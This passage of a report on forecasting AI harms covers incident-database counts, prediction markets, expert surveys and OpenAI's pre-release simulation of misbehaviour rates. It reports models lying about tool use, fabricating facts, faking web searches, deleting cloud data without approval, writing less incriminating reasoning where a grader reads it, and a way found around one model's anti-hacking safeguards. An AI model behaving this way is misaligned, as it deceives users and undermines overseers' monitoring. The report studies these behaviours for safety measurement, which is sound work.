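The domain labels are uncertain because language models assign them. In MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts and eight language models classified the same ten incidents. On risk domains, most of the models agreed with the experts' final labels about as often as the two experts had agreed with each other. But with only ten incidents, one changed label moves the agreement rate by ten percentage points. MIT plans to relabel the whole archive with a better model, which will change the domain totals for past years. Anyone forecasting a domain's count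 should therefore state which version of the labels will be used to score the forecast.

### Six to eleven times by 2030?

The team's headline was that incidents could increase 6 to 11 times by 2030. It got these numbers by dividing the ends of its 2030 range, 1,250 and 2,500, by 215. It described 215 as the figure for 2025, but that was its count for 2024.

| Starting point | Increase by 2030 |
|---|---|
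| 215 (team's count for 2024) | 6 to 12 times |
| 302 (model's median for 2025) | 4 to 8 times |
| 362 (AI Index total for 2025) | 3.5 to 7 times |

The team also called the two ends of the range the best and worst cases, but a 90% range leaves a 10% chance of a result outside it. The range covers steady growth of between 28% and 47% a year from 362. The count grew by 52%, 56% and 55% in the last three years, using Stanford's figures for 2024 and 2025. The 2030 total would pass 3,200 if that pace continued, and would be about 900 if growth slowed to 20% a year. Both seem possible, since nobody knows how AI use, press interest or the database's budget will change over five years, and the backtest covered only forecasts one year ahead.

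### What moves the count besides failures

Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told Booth that the rise in incidents partly reflects greater media scrutiny of AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, points out that media attention can also lower the count, because AI failures become less newsworthy as they become routine, and more of them go unreported. The two effects could cancel out or follow one another, and forecasters can't tell which comes next from a trend fitted to past totals.

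Self-driving cars are one of the few areas where the AIID can be compared with a more complete record, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared the monthly number of these reports with the number of self-driving incidents in the AIID from 2019 to early 2025. The correlation was 0.12, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for late reporting raised the correlation only to 0.20.

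The comparison is a little unfair because the AIID isn't meant to list every minor collision and never recorded more than four such incidents in a month. Its total across all kinds of AI may follow the real trend better. Still, forecasts of California's collisions based on the AIID's monthly counts would have been little better than forecasts that ignored those counts.

Publicity can also generate more publicity. Early in 2026 a post on the AIID's blog described deepfake-enabled fraud as "a default business model". Abraham and colleagues recount that four days later the *Guardian* ran the headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". A story like that encourages other reporters to look for deepfake fraud, and their articles can become new entries in the database.

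The OECD's monitor gives some support to the idea that press interest drives the numbers. It recorded a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026, but the OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. (The monitor's counts are also the subject of a question on the forecasting site Good Judgment Open.)

Editors' choices also affect the count. Atherton (2026) writes in *AI Incident Roundup* that false videos around Kosovo's election led him to search local news for earlier cases that the international press had missed. His search added a cluster of Kosovo incidents between May and July 2026, and he warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. A forecaster could not have predicted this cluster from trends in AI, but might have by asking Atherton about his plans.

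The editors' time is limited as well. McGregor (2026), in *Funding the AIID*, writes that the project has a tight budget and that its costs have begun to rise. A large grant could raise the count and a funding crisis could lower it, even if AI systems failed as often as before.

One entry can describe a single person or a whole population of users. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that their 12 entries on chatbots and self-harm covered between about 10,000 and 110,000 conversations.

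### Event date or entry date

Reporting lag, the time between an incident and its publication or entry in a database, varies a great deal. Abraham and colleagues found an average lag of 170 days before publication for self-driving cars, but a median of one day for deepfakes since 2021. The average for cars is partly due to a few very late reports, and the curve the researchers fitted implies a median of about 17 days. Published incidents can take days, weeks or months to enter a database, according to *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a paper on AI systems that deceive their users.

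Atherton's roundup lists 148 incidents that editors added between May and July 2026 and gives the date each one occurred. Only 38% happened in those three months.

| Date of the event | Incidents added, May to July 2026 |
|---|---|
| May to July 2026 | 56 |
| January to April 2026 | 35 |
| 2025 | 41 |
| 2024 or earlier | 12 |
| No date given | 4 |

The 41 incidents from 2025 change the hackathon forecast's score. Stanford's total of 362 must be a count by event date, because totals for past years keep changing, according to the report, and that would hardly happen if it counted entries by the year editors added them. The report's other incident data end in January 2026, so the 362 almost certainly excludes these 41. Adding them gives about 403, which raises the model's error from 60 to about 101. The error of the repeated-growth rule, which was tiny only because of when Stanford counted,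 rises from 2 to 39.

Lag may also help explain why the forecast for 2025 was too low. The team estimated the year's total by dividing the number of incidents recorded so far by the share of a year's incidents that usually happen by that month. Suppose 80% of a year's incidents happen by the end of October, but editors have added only three-quarters of those by then. If the database holds 180 incidents, dividing by 0.8 gives 225 for the year. Correcting for the missing entries first gives 240 by the end of October and 300 for the year. The team acknowledged this problem and suggested using the weekly snapshots to measure the lag.

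Nowcasting means estimating the current total from incomplete records. Public health agencies do it when they have not yet received reports of all recent cases of a disease. It works best when the reporting delay is stable, but a project like Atherton's Kosovo search can add months of old incidents at once. McGregor (2026) concluded in a May talk, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, that nowcasting AI incidents is possible "but also super hard".

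A forecaster can specify what is being counted. One option is "On 1 February 2027, the AIID will list between 300 and 480 incidents with an incident date in 2026." Another is "Editors will add between 450 and 600 new incidents to the AIID between 1 January and 31 December 2026." The ranges are only examples, and each would need a probability. The first forecast comes closer to measuring how many failures happened, but it needs a fixed date for reading the total because later additions would change it. The second is easier to check but reflects the editors' work more. The hackathon team gave yearly totals without a date for reading them.

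### Where 2026 stands

Counted by the date they were added to the AI Incident Database, incidents in 2026 are on pace to be well above the forecast of 438. Atherton's roundup to the end of January 2026 stopped at incident 1361, and the newest entry on the database's front page on 21 September was incident 1697, so editors had added about 336 incidents in less than eight months. They probably added another 36 in January, a third of the 108 that the roundup covers for November to January. At that pace, the year's total would be about 515.

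The total by event date is likely to be lower, because editors also add incidents from earlier years. Two of the five newest incidents on the front page in September dated from 2022 and 2024, and 61% of the 148 added between May and July happened in 2026. If editors add incidents at the same pace until the end of January 2027, they will have added about 530 in twelve months. If 61% of those happened in 2026, the year's total will be about 325. The share should rise as more of the year passes, and at 80% the total would be about 425.

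The forecast of 438 would then be too low for the number of entries added during 2026, and somewhat too high for the number of 2026 events recorded by the start of February 2027. Late additions could still bring the second number up to 438 by the end of 2027.

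## Crowd and expert forecasts of AI harms

The hackathon team's model could only extend past trends, but people can also take into account a new law or a product launch. Forecasting sites and surveys ask many people for a number and usually report the median or average. However many people answer, nobody can judge the forecast's accuracy until it can be checked. Questions about AI harm differ greatly in how soon they can be checked and in how closely they describe a failure that the public would notice.

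### Healthcare incidents in the OECD's monitor

In early 2026 the drug company Roche sponsored a contest on Good Judgment Open. In one question, *How many total AI incidents and hazards* (2026), forecasters predicted how many AI incidents and hazards the OECD's monitor would record in healthcare, drugs and biotechnology from February to May 2026. The question page listed the totals for the same months of 2024 (59) and 2025 (103). The site started with 20% on each of five ranges, and on the first day the crowd moved most of the probability to the middle one. The table shows the log score that this first-day forecast would earn for each result.

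| Total, February to May 2026 | Crowd's probability on the first day | Log score if the total falls here |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 75 | 0% | infinite |
| 75 to 104 | 7% | 2.66 |
| 105 to 134 | 72.5% | 0.32 |
| 135 to 164 | 18.5% | 1.69 |
| 165 or more | 2% | 3.91 |

An even split, with 20% on every range, would score 1.61 whatever the total, so the crowd's forecast beats it only if the total is between 105 and 134. The obvious rules all give totals outside that range. Repeating the 2025 total gives 103, repeating the increase of 44 gives 147, and repeating the percentage increase gives 180. The forecasters may have seen a slowdown in the monitor's latest monthly figures. But this forecast is from the first day, when probably only a few people had answered, and first-day forecasts can change a lot.

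The question is easy to resolve. Anyone can set the industry filter on the OECD's chart and add up four monthly totals. The ranges cover every possible result without overlapping, and nobody has to judge a machine's intentions, as Toews did. However, the rules don't name the day for reading the chart, so a late correction could change the result if the total is close to a boundary.

The total is a much weaker measure of failures, though. OECD's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Frequently Give Inaccurate Medical Advice* (2026), one of the monitor's entries from late May, covers a Penn State study in which chatbots answered everyday health questions with about 76% accuracy. OECD's *Potential Risks of AI Chatbots in Medical Patient Management Highlighted* (2026), an entry from June, counts as a hazard although researchers had tested the models only on simulated patients. Neither entry reports harm to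 a specific patient. The total goes up if newspapers cover more studies of medical chatbots, so someone could forecast it accurately without predicting any failures.

The site accepted forecasts until 29 May, when the chart already had complete figures for three of the four months. Someone who first answered that week had a far easier task than someone who answered in February, so a fair comparison of scores uses forecasts made on the same date.

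Good Judgment Open's *Roche AI Challenge 2026* (2026) awarded gold badges only to forecasters in the top 10%. A forecaster in the middle of the field gains nothing from a slightly better score and may have a better chance of a badge by submitting a more extreme probability than they believe. A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts only if forecasters want the best expected score, and contestants may care more about their rank.

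### Disasters with distant deadlines

Forecasters focus more on much larger harms. Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* covers events that cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in economic damage. In January 2025, the community forecast from 136 forecasters was 80%. It was still 80% in October, when Metaculus also showed a 40% chance of a larger disaster, with at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage.

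Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* uses nearly the same threshold as the smaller Metaculus question and breaks the forecast down by year.

| Disaster by the end of | Price in July 2025 | Price in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 15% | 8% |
| 2026 | 34% | 25% |
| 2027 | 45% | 45% |
| 2028 | 53% | 54% |
| 2029 | 55% | 62% |
| 2030 | 71% | 71% |

As 2025 neared its end, traders cut the probability for that year by almost half but left the probability for 2030 unchanged. The July prices also imply a 2% chance that the first such disaster would happen in 2029 and a 16% chance for 2030. It is hard to think of a reason why the risk would jump that much in a year, so it is more likely that few people were trading the distant years.

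Manifold's criteria count each death as $10 million of damage, so 100 deaths equal $1 billion. The damage must come from a single event and follow directly from the decisions, actions or output of an advanced AI system. Ordinary software bugs don't count, nor do most falls in share prices. The market's creator, Oleg Eterevsky, had to clarify the rules several times. He would count a disaster that a person ordered if the AI did the planning, but not a bombing in which terrorists used ChatGPT to build an ordinary bomb they could have built from a manual. Metaculus requires a malfunction, so a disaster that an AI system caused by following orders would count only on Manifold.

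One commenter asked whether the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty security update crashed millions of computers, would have counted if a chatbot had written the bug. Eterevsky was reluctant to blame the AI for code that a human had reviewed and submitted. This position could easily determine how the market resolves, since programmers now leave much of their code to AI.

An expert panel gave lower numbers. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, superforecasters and the public how likely AI is to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports median probabilities of 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Experts and superforecasters gave a one-in-four chance of such an event by 2031. If that figure is conditional on the event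 happening by 2050, as their figure for 2035 is, the experts' overall probability for 2031 is only about 16%.

These answers conflict with the 40% on Metaculus. The larger Metaculus disaster requires more deaths or damage than the institute's question does, and also a malfunction, so almost any event that qualified there would qualify for the institute's question too. The Metaculus probability should therefore be lower than the institute's, but it is well above even 25%. The dates differ too little to explain this. At least one of the groups is badly wrong, though we may not know which until 2032.

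Waiting a year or two will hardly help show which forecast is better. Spread evenly over six years, a 40% risk is about 8% a year and a 16% risk is about 3% a year. A year without a disaster would therefore favour the lower forecast by less than 1.1 to 1. A disaster would favour the higher one by about 2.5 to 1, which is stronger evidence but still only one result.

Early results would also be biased, because a question about whether something will happen before 2032 can resolve early only as "yes". Someone who graded these questions in 2028 would see only "yes" resolutions, so the forecasters who gave the highest probabilities would look best. A fair grader would have to wait for every deadline or score separate forecasts for each year, as Manifold's market allows.

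Questions with nearer deadlines can be scored sooner. In September 2023 Metaculus opened *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023), which asked whether an attack in which language models played an important part would happen before 2025. It resolved "no", and the final community forecast was 0.4%. The forecasts from the first weeks would be a better test, because the last ones were made when the deadline was close and no qualifying attack had happened.

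The institute's panel also forecast the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which people can check soon. Losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2026, the median expert expected $25 billion if AI progress through 2030 is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. Nobody will know which forecast applies until 2030, so a total of $28 billion would not show whether the panel was accurate, though a total of $50 billion would count against both forecasts.

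Even the meaning of a survey number can be unclear. In the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, a reader objected that a report had presented predicted vote shares as probabilities, and the institute changed the wording. If everyone is sure that a candidate will get 55% of the vote, the candidate's probability of winning is close to 100%, not 55%.

Some expert surveys include no questions about checkable events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The 272 participants rated 24 kinds of risk and gave five of them, including "power centralization", more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes even if society takes pragmatic precautions. The study was meant to help governments decide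 what to work on, and such ratings can do that, but they can't show who is good at forecasting, because no one can look up whether power has become catastrophically centralised.

### Forecasts of OpenAI's risk levels

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, surveyed 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 about what would happen in AI by the end of 2025. The research group Epoch AI later analysed the results with the organisers. Most respondents had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

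Four of the survey questions concerned OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, under which the company rated the dangers of its models as low, medium, high or critical. They asked whether OpenAI would report a higher level in each of four areas (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). The ratings described what a model could do before OpenAI added safeguards.

| Area | Increase in question | Median forecast | Result | Brier score |
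|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.1225 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Void | None |

The average of the three scores is 0.2575. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is slightly better.

Three questions are too few to show that the group lacked skill. If its probabilities were right and the events were independent, the chance of all three increases happening would be 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.65, or 11.7%. If the true probabilities were all 50%, it would be 12.5%. The results therefore favour the ignorant forecaster by only 1.07 to 1, which is practically no evidence. The group would have won if its median on the CBRN question had been 32% instead of 30%. The events were also not independent, because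 one company rated all the models and a single powerful model could raise several levels at once.

The group's score suffered mostly because of the CBRN question. Epoch AI read some forecasters' reasons and found that many doubted a model could invent a truly new threat. They were apparently right about that, but it was the harder of two ways to meet OpenAI's definition of "high". A model could also qualify by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training, and Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5.2 seems to have met this condition.

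A higher risk level means that OpenAI believes a model could help someone do harm, even if nobody has used it that way, so the level can rise without a public failure. OpenAI also decides the rating, so the forecasters were predicting what a company would publish about itself. Some of them thought it would avoid reporting increases, and Epoch AI suggests that this lowered their probabilities slightly.

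### Voided questions

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the framework with a version that had no category for persuasion. The company planned to handle the risk by restricting political uses of its products and investigating influence campaigns. The survey's organisers voided the question because it depended on a rating that OpenAI would never publish.

Binksmith and colleagues almost voided the CBRN question as well, because OpenAI now tracked only biological and chemical capabilities. In May they expected to mark both questions "ambiguous", but they later resolved the CBRN one as "yes". Without that question, the group's average score would have been 0.14 instead of 0.26, which would have been much better than the ignorant forecaster's. The decision to count it therefore affected the average more than the forecasters' knowledge of cybersecurity or autonomy did.

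Metaculus hosts copies of the survey questions. In mid-2025 nine forecasters there gave the CBRN question, *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI*, a 40% chance of resolving "yes". Metaculus was due to resolve it on 1 January 2026, but in July 2026 it was still unresolved and at 10%, though AI Digest had already resolved its own version "yes". Someone who entered the same forecast in both places could have received a score from only one of them.

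Counting the persuasion question would also have changed the group's average, which over four questions would have been 0.23 if it had resolved "no" and 0.28 if it had resolved "yes". Voided questions can also distort a whole set of forecasts. A company that controls a rating could drop a category just before it became embarrassing, which would remove the questions most likely to resolve "yes". Nothing suggests that OpenAI had this motive.

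Forecasters can reduce the problem by writing a fallback into the criteria. For the CBRN question, the fallback might have read: "If OpenAI renames or divides this category, a 'high' rating in any successor category that covers biological weapons counts." For persuasion, the organisers could have named outside experts to apply the old definition. Ideally, the person who makes such decisions would not be a contestant. Eli Lifland was in charge of resolving the survey's questions and also forecast. He explains in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that he stayed anonymous on the leaderboard for this reason.

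### A better record on benchmarks

The same people did much better at forecasting benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI ability.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
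| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four tests scored in percentages, the median forecast was wrong by an average of 10 percentage points. A forecast of no change would have been wrong by 40. Assuming no change is a weak baseline for a year of rapid progress, but the gap is large enough to suggest skill. The near-perfect result on FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high afterwards.

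Forecasts about AI's effects on the world were worse. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the result was $30.4 billion. Respondents could also give ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. These ranges contained the answer 70 to 87% of the time on the benchmarks, but only 58% on revenue. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third overall, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she "did fine" on OpenAI's risk levels but "completely bombed" the revenue question.

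Epoch AI thinks the forecasters did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. Good data on public failures is even scarcer, so forecasts of them could have the same problem. The median respondent also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. People who think about AI every day may overestimate how much everyone else notices it, and therefore how often an AI failure will become a national story.

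### The near miss of June 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked in its survey when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave this a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Those who expected it early pointed to powers the EU would gain in August 2026. Sceptics argued that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company may release it.

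The survey closed on 10 June. Two days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans, so it cut off everyone. The order reportedly followed Amazon's discovery of a way around Fable 5's safeguards against malicious hacking. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after the government lifted the restrictions.

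The order did not count for the institute's question because Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. If the government had acted four days earlier, the question would probably have resolved as "yes".

An even closer case followed on 26 June, when OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request. The request limited the model's initial release, but it was not an order. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday* describes the delay as forced and reports that the Commerce Department approved the public launch after further tests, though no binding standards for such releases existed. The institute said it would watch events around GPT-5.6 to see whether they met its criteria.

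After the Fable 5 order, someone created the Manifold market *Will a government mandate restrict access to an OpenAI or xAI model*. It covers released and unreleased models but excludes informal requests that a company chooses to follow. In June 2026 it stood at 40%, with only five traders.

| Event | Institute's question | Manifold's market |
|---|---|---|
| Order to suspend access to Fable 5 | Does not count, because the model was already public | Does not count, because Anthropic made the model |
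| Request to limit the release of GPT-5.6 | Depends on whether a request can "restrict" a release | Does not count, unless the request was legally binding |

Near misses should not change a score. If a forecaster could claim to be "almost right" after the Fable 5 order, a sceptic could claim the same if a later order qualified by only a few hours. But near misses should change the next forecast. In June the US government showed that it was willing to restrict a leading model and had a legal means to do it. An expert who had said 25% by 2028 then had good reason to raise that estimate, even though the question was still open.

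## Forecasting misbehaviour rates before a model is released

Expert panels and crowds often have to forecast the behaviour of models they can't use yet, but a developer can run a new model before anyone else and count how often it misbehaves. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method it calls deployment simulation, which turns such counts into forecasts. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues explain the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* and test it on several versions of the model behind ChatGPT. They forecast misbehaviour rates, the shares of a model's responses that show defined kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as lying about having used a tool.

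### Replaying old conversations

Safety testers often choose prompts because they are difficult, so the results show how a model performs on hard cases but not how often those cases will come up. GPT-5.2 broke OpenAI's rules on hateful content 2.1% of the time on the company's set of difficult prompts, compared with about 0.018% in real use.

Deployment simulation starts from ordinary conversations instead:

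1. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. The researchers add anything important to their list, then fix a grader for each behaviour. A grader is a written prompt that tells another model, GPT-5 Thinking, how to decide whether a reply shows the behaviour.
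5. The share of replies that the grader flags becomes the forecast.
6. After release, the researchers run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

For example, if a user described a rash to GPT-5.2 and then asked whether to see a doctor, GPT-5.4 would read the whole exchange and write its own answer to the last question.

The graders act as the resolver, and fixing them in advance prevents the kind of argument that followed Toews's prediction. But if a grader misses about half of all lies both before and after release, a forecast of the measured rate can be accurate even though the true rate is about twice as high.

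Real conversations also make it harder for a model to detect that it is being tested. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

The sample leaves out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who have not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It also leaves out software that other companies build on OpenAI's models, so the forecast would not cover a failure in an airline's chatbot, even if the chatbot ran on GPT-5.4.

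### The GPT-5.4 test

For GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI released in March 2026, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 behaviours. Eleven concern harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as harassment and encouraging a user's delusions. The other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as claiming to have finished a task. The researchers preregistered three hypotheses, filing them publicly before they looked at the results:

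- Deployment simulation would be more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would not change.
- It would be more accurate than forecasts from OpenAI's difficult prompts.
- No new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in more than about 0.003% of ChatGPT replies.

The difficult prompts come from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. To turn the test results into forecasts, the researchers compared three earlier models' failure rates on the prompts with their rates in real use. They fitted a line to the logarithms of these rates and used it to predict GPT-5.4's rate in real use. They could do this for only nine of the 20 behaviours.

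They scored the forecasts by negative log-likelihood, which is the log score averaged over all the replies. If the forecast rate is p and the grader flags K of N replies,

Score = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] ÷ N

The researchers added half a case to each count before calculating a rate, so that no forecast was exactly zero.

This score gives common behaviours much more weight. The penalty for being wrong by a factor of two is 100 times as large for a behaviour found in 300 replies per 100,000 as for one found in 3. For a rare behaviour, the score also penalises a forecast ten times too high nearly five times as heavily as one ten times too low, though a company deciding whether to release a model should usually worry more about the underestimate.

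Deployment simulation beat the difficult prompts (p = 0.047) but not the assumption that nothing would change (p = 0.66). Here p is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the simulation if neither method were better. The researchers calculated it by taking the difference between the two methods' scores for each of the nine behaviours and trying all 512 combinations of plus and minus signs. In the comparison with the difficult prompts, 24 combinations were at least as favourable as the real result.

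The table shows four of the forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Helping with non-violent crime | 13 | 12 | 11 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The forecast for lying about tools was a success, because assuming no change would have missed a threefold increase. But the forecast for fabricated facts was wrong by enough to cancel out that gain. The row on non-violent crime shows how forecasts based on difficult prompts can fail. GPT-5.4 gave no bad replies to the difficult prompts in that category, so the fitted line predicted only 0.7 cases per 100,000.

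### Three versions of the forecast

Whether these results count as forecasts made before release depends on the version. Williams and colleagues report all three.

| Version | Against no change | Against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, described as before release | Better on 11 of 20, p = 0.64 | Better on 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but before the team saw the results | Better on 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | Better on 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
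| Final, after corrections | Better on 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | Better on 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

The March forecasts did not clearly beat either alternative. After OpenAI released GPT-5.4, the researchers made the simulation more realistic and replaced those forecasts with new ones in April. The April forecasts were outcome-blinded, meaning that nobody on the team had looked at the measurements that would be used to score them, but they came too late for OpenAI to use in deciding whether to release the model.

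After seeing the results, the researchers found two mistakes. They had miscalculated the forecasts from difficult prompts, and correcting them made that method look better. They had also entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look worse than it was. Both corrections made their own method look worse by comparison, and they write that the final p = 0.047 should not count as confirmation.

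Even the March date is a little unclear. The researchers planned to start measuring seven days after release. Their sample starts on 12 March, which implies a release on 5 March, the day before they filed the forecasts. Time zones could explain the difference.

The third hypothesis held up, since the audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misaligned behaviour. A behaviour at the 0.003% threshold would have appeared about 20 times in that sample. The conclusion depends on the audit detecting any behaviour that occurs at least ten times, and there is little evidence that it does. The researchers know of only one new behaviour that arose in the period they studied. Their audit would have caught it, but they checked this only afterwards.

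### Large changes

A company may care more about which problems are getting worse than about exact rates. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, against 54% for standard tests. The article doesn't mention that the forecasts did no better than assuming no change.

These percentages are 12 of 13 and 7 of 13. In all 13 cases, which come from three releases, the real rate of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Only four cases come from GPT-5.4, where the simulation was right about all four and the difficult prompts were right about two. The researchers worked out the predictions for the other nine after the results were known.

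Three of the six misses for the difficult prompts concern extremist content. Every model in these comparisons passed every prompt on that subject, so the test predicted no change each time. Excluding extremism, the simulation gets 9 of 10 right and the prompts get 7 of 10. The three misses are still a fair criticism of the prompts, because a test that every model passes can't show which model is worse.

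The simulation also came closer than the assumption of no change for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 for GPT-5.4. However, this comparison includes only cases where assuming no change was bound to be badly wrong, and nobody knows before release which cases those will be. A forecaster could only select the behaviours for which the simulation predicts a large change. In the published figures, eight forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation was closer than the assumption of no change in four of them, which is no better than chance.

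The researchers also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale, across 60 results from three releases. Some behaviours are common in every model and others are always rare, so forecasts can correlate strongly with real rates without predicting how a new model will differ from the last. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation with the real rates of about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates.

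### Why the calculator forecast failed

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model does a sum with its browser tool and behaves as though it had searched the web. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4 and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. In a sample of 700,000 replies, that is about 246 cases instead of 12, so chance can't explain the difference.

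There were two likely explanations for the errors. GPT-5.4's users might have asked different questions from GPT-5.2's, or the simulation might have differed from the real ChatGPT. To separate the two explanations, the researchers had GPT-5.4 rewrite its own replies in real GPT-5.4 conversations. This removed any difference in the questions, so the remaining error had to come from the simulation or from chance. Most of the large errors remained. With a perfect simulation, forecasts based on GPT-5.2's conversations would have been off by a factor of only about 2.5 at worst.

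Williams and colleagues suspect that they generated the replies with different software from what ChatGPT runs on, and they say they have since fixed this. Calculator hacking depends on how the browser tool works, so it may be especially sensitive to such differences.

The explanation is encouraging, because engineers can improve a simulation but can't control what users will ask. It also suggests that forecasters could reduce the error by applying the simulated change between two models to the older model's real rate. The simulated harassment rate barely changed, from 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 to 36.5 for GPT-5.4. Comparing GPT-5.4's simulated rate with GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 would wrongly suggest a large improvement. Applying the simulated change to that real rate gives a forecast of 54, much closer to the 63.4 that the researchers found.

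### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares one simulation with another in this way. It forecasts that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models, will produce about as much harmful content overall as GPT-5.5, but 40% more rule-breaking sexual content and about 40% fewer bad responses to users with mental health problems. OpenAI counted a change as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and didn't adjust for testing many behaviours. If it tested ten independent behaviours and none had changed, that standard could still give at least one false alarm up to 65% of the time.

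In the same document, OpenAI acknowledges that it changed its simulation too much to check the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly, and promises to make such checks a priority. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) had predicted harassment in about 56 of every 100,000 replies, before counting the effect of filters and other safeguards. The GPT-5.6 forecast was 8.6, but the new simulation found no significant change in harassment between the two models, so most of the difference probably comes from how OpenAI measures harassment. It is reasonable to improve a method, but a forecaster who wants to score earlier forecasts has to keep a copy of the old measuring procedure until the results are in.

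Public embarrassments increasingly involve agents, which are harder to simulate than chatbots. An agent might delete a file or send a message, and a developer can't let an untested model do that on real systems. OpenAI uses another language model to simulate the tools' response to each command. When this model could consult the original conversation, the code, and records of past responses, a judge trying to pick the real transcript chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected from guessing. Without those resources, the judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time.

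OpenAI used this method on its employees' coding tasks before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol. It forecast an increase in actions that a user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval, and reports an increase of similar size in actual use inside the company. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) forecasts about 53% fewer serious flags for the new model than for GPT-5.6 Sol.

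Part of that improvement could be an illusion, because the grader judges an agent by its written reasoning, and OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information. But in tests that counted outcomes in simulated workplaces, unintended harm occurred in 3.4% of cases for Astra and 18.8% for Sol, so much of the improvement is probably real.

These simulations replayed only ChatGPT conversations and employees' coding tasks, so they would not have been a good way to forecast the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which began during a hacking test.

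### What outsiders can do with public conversations

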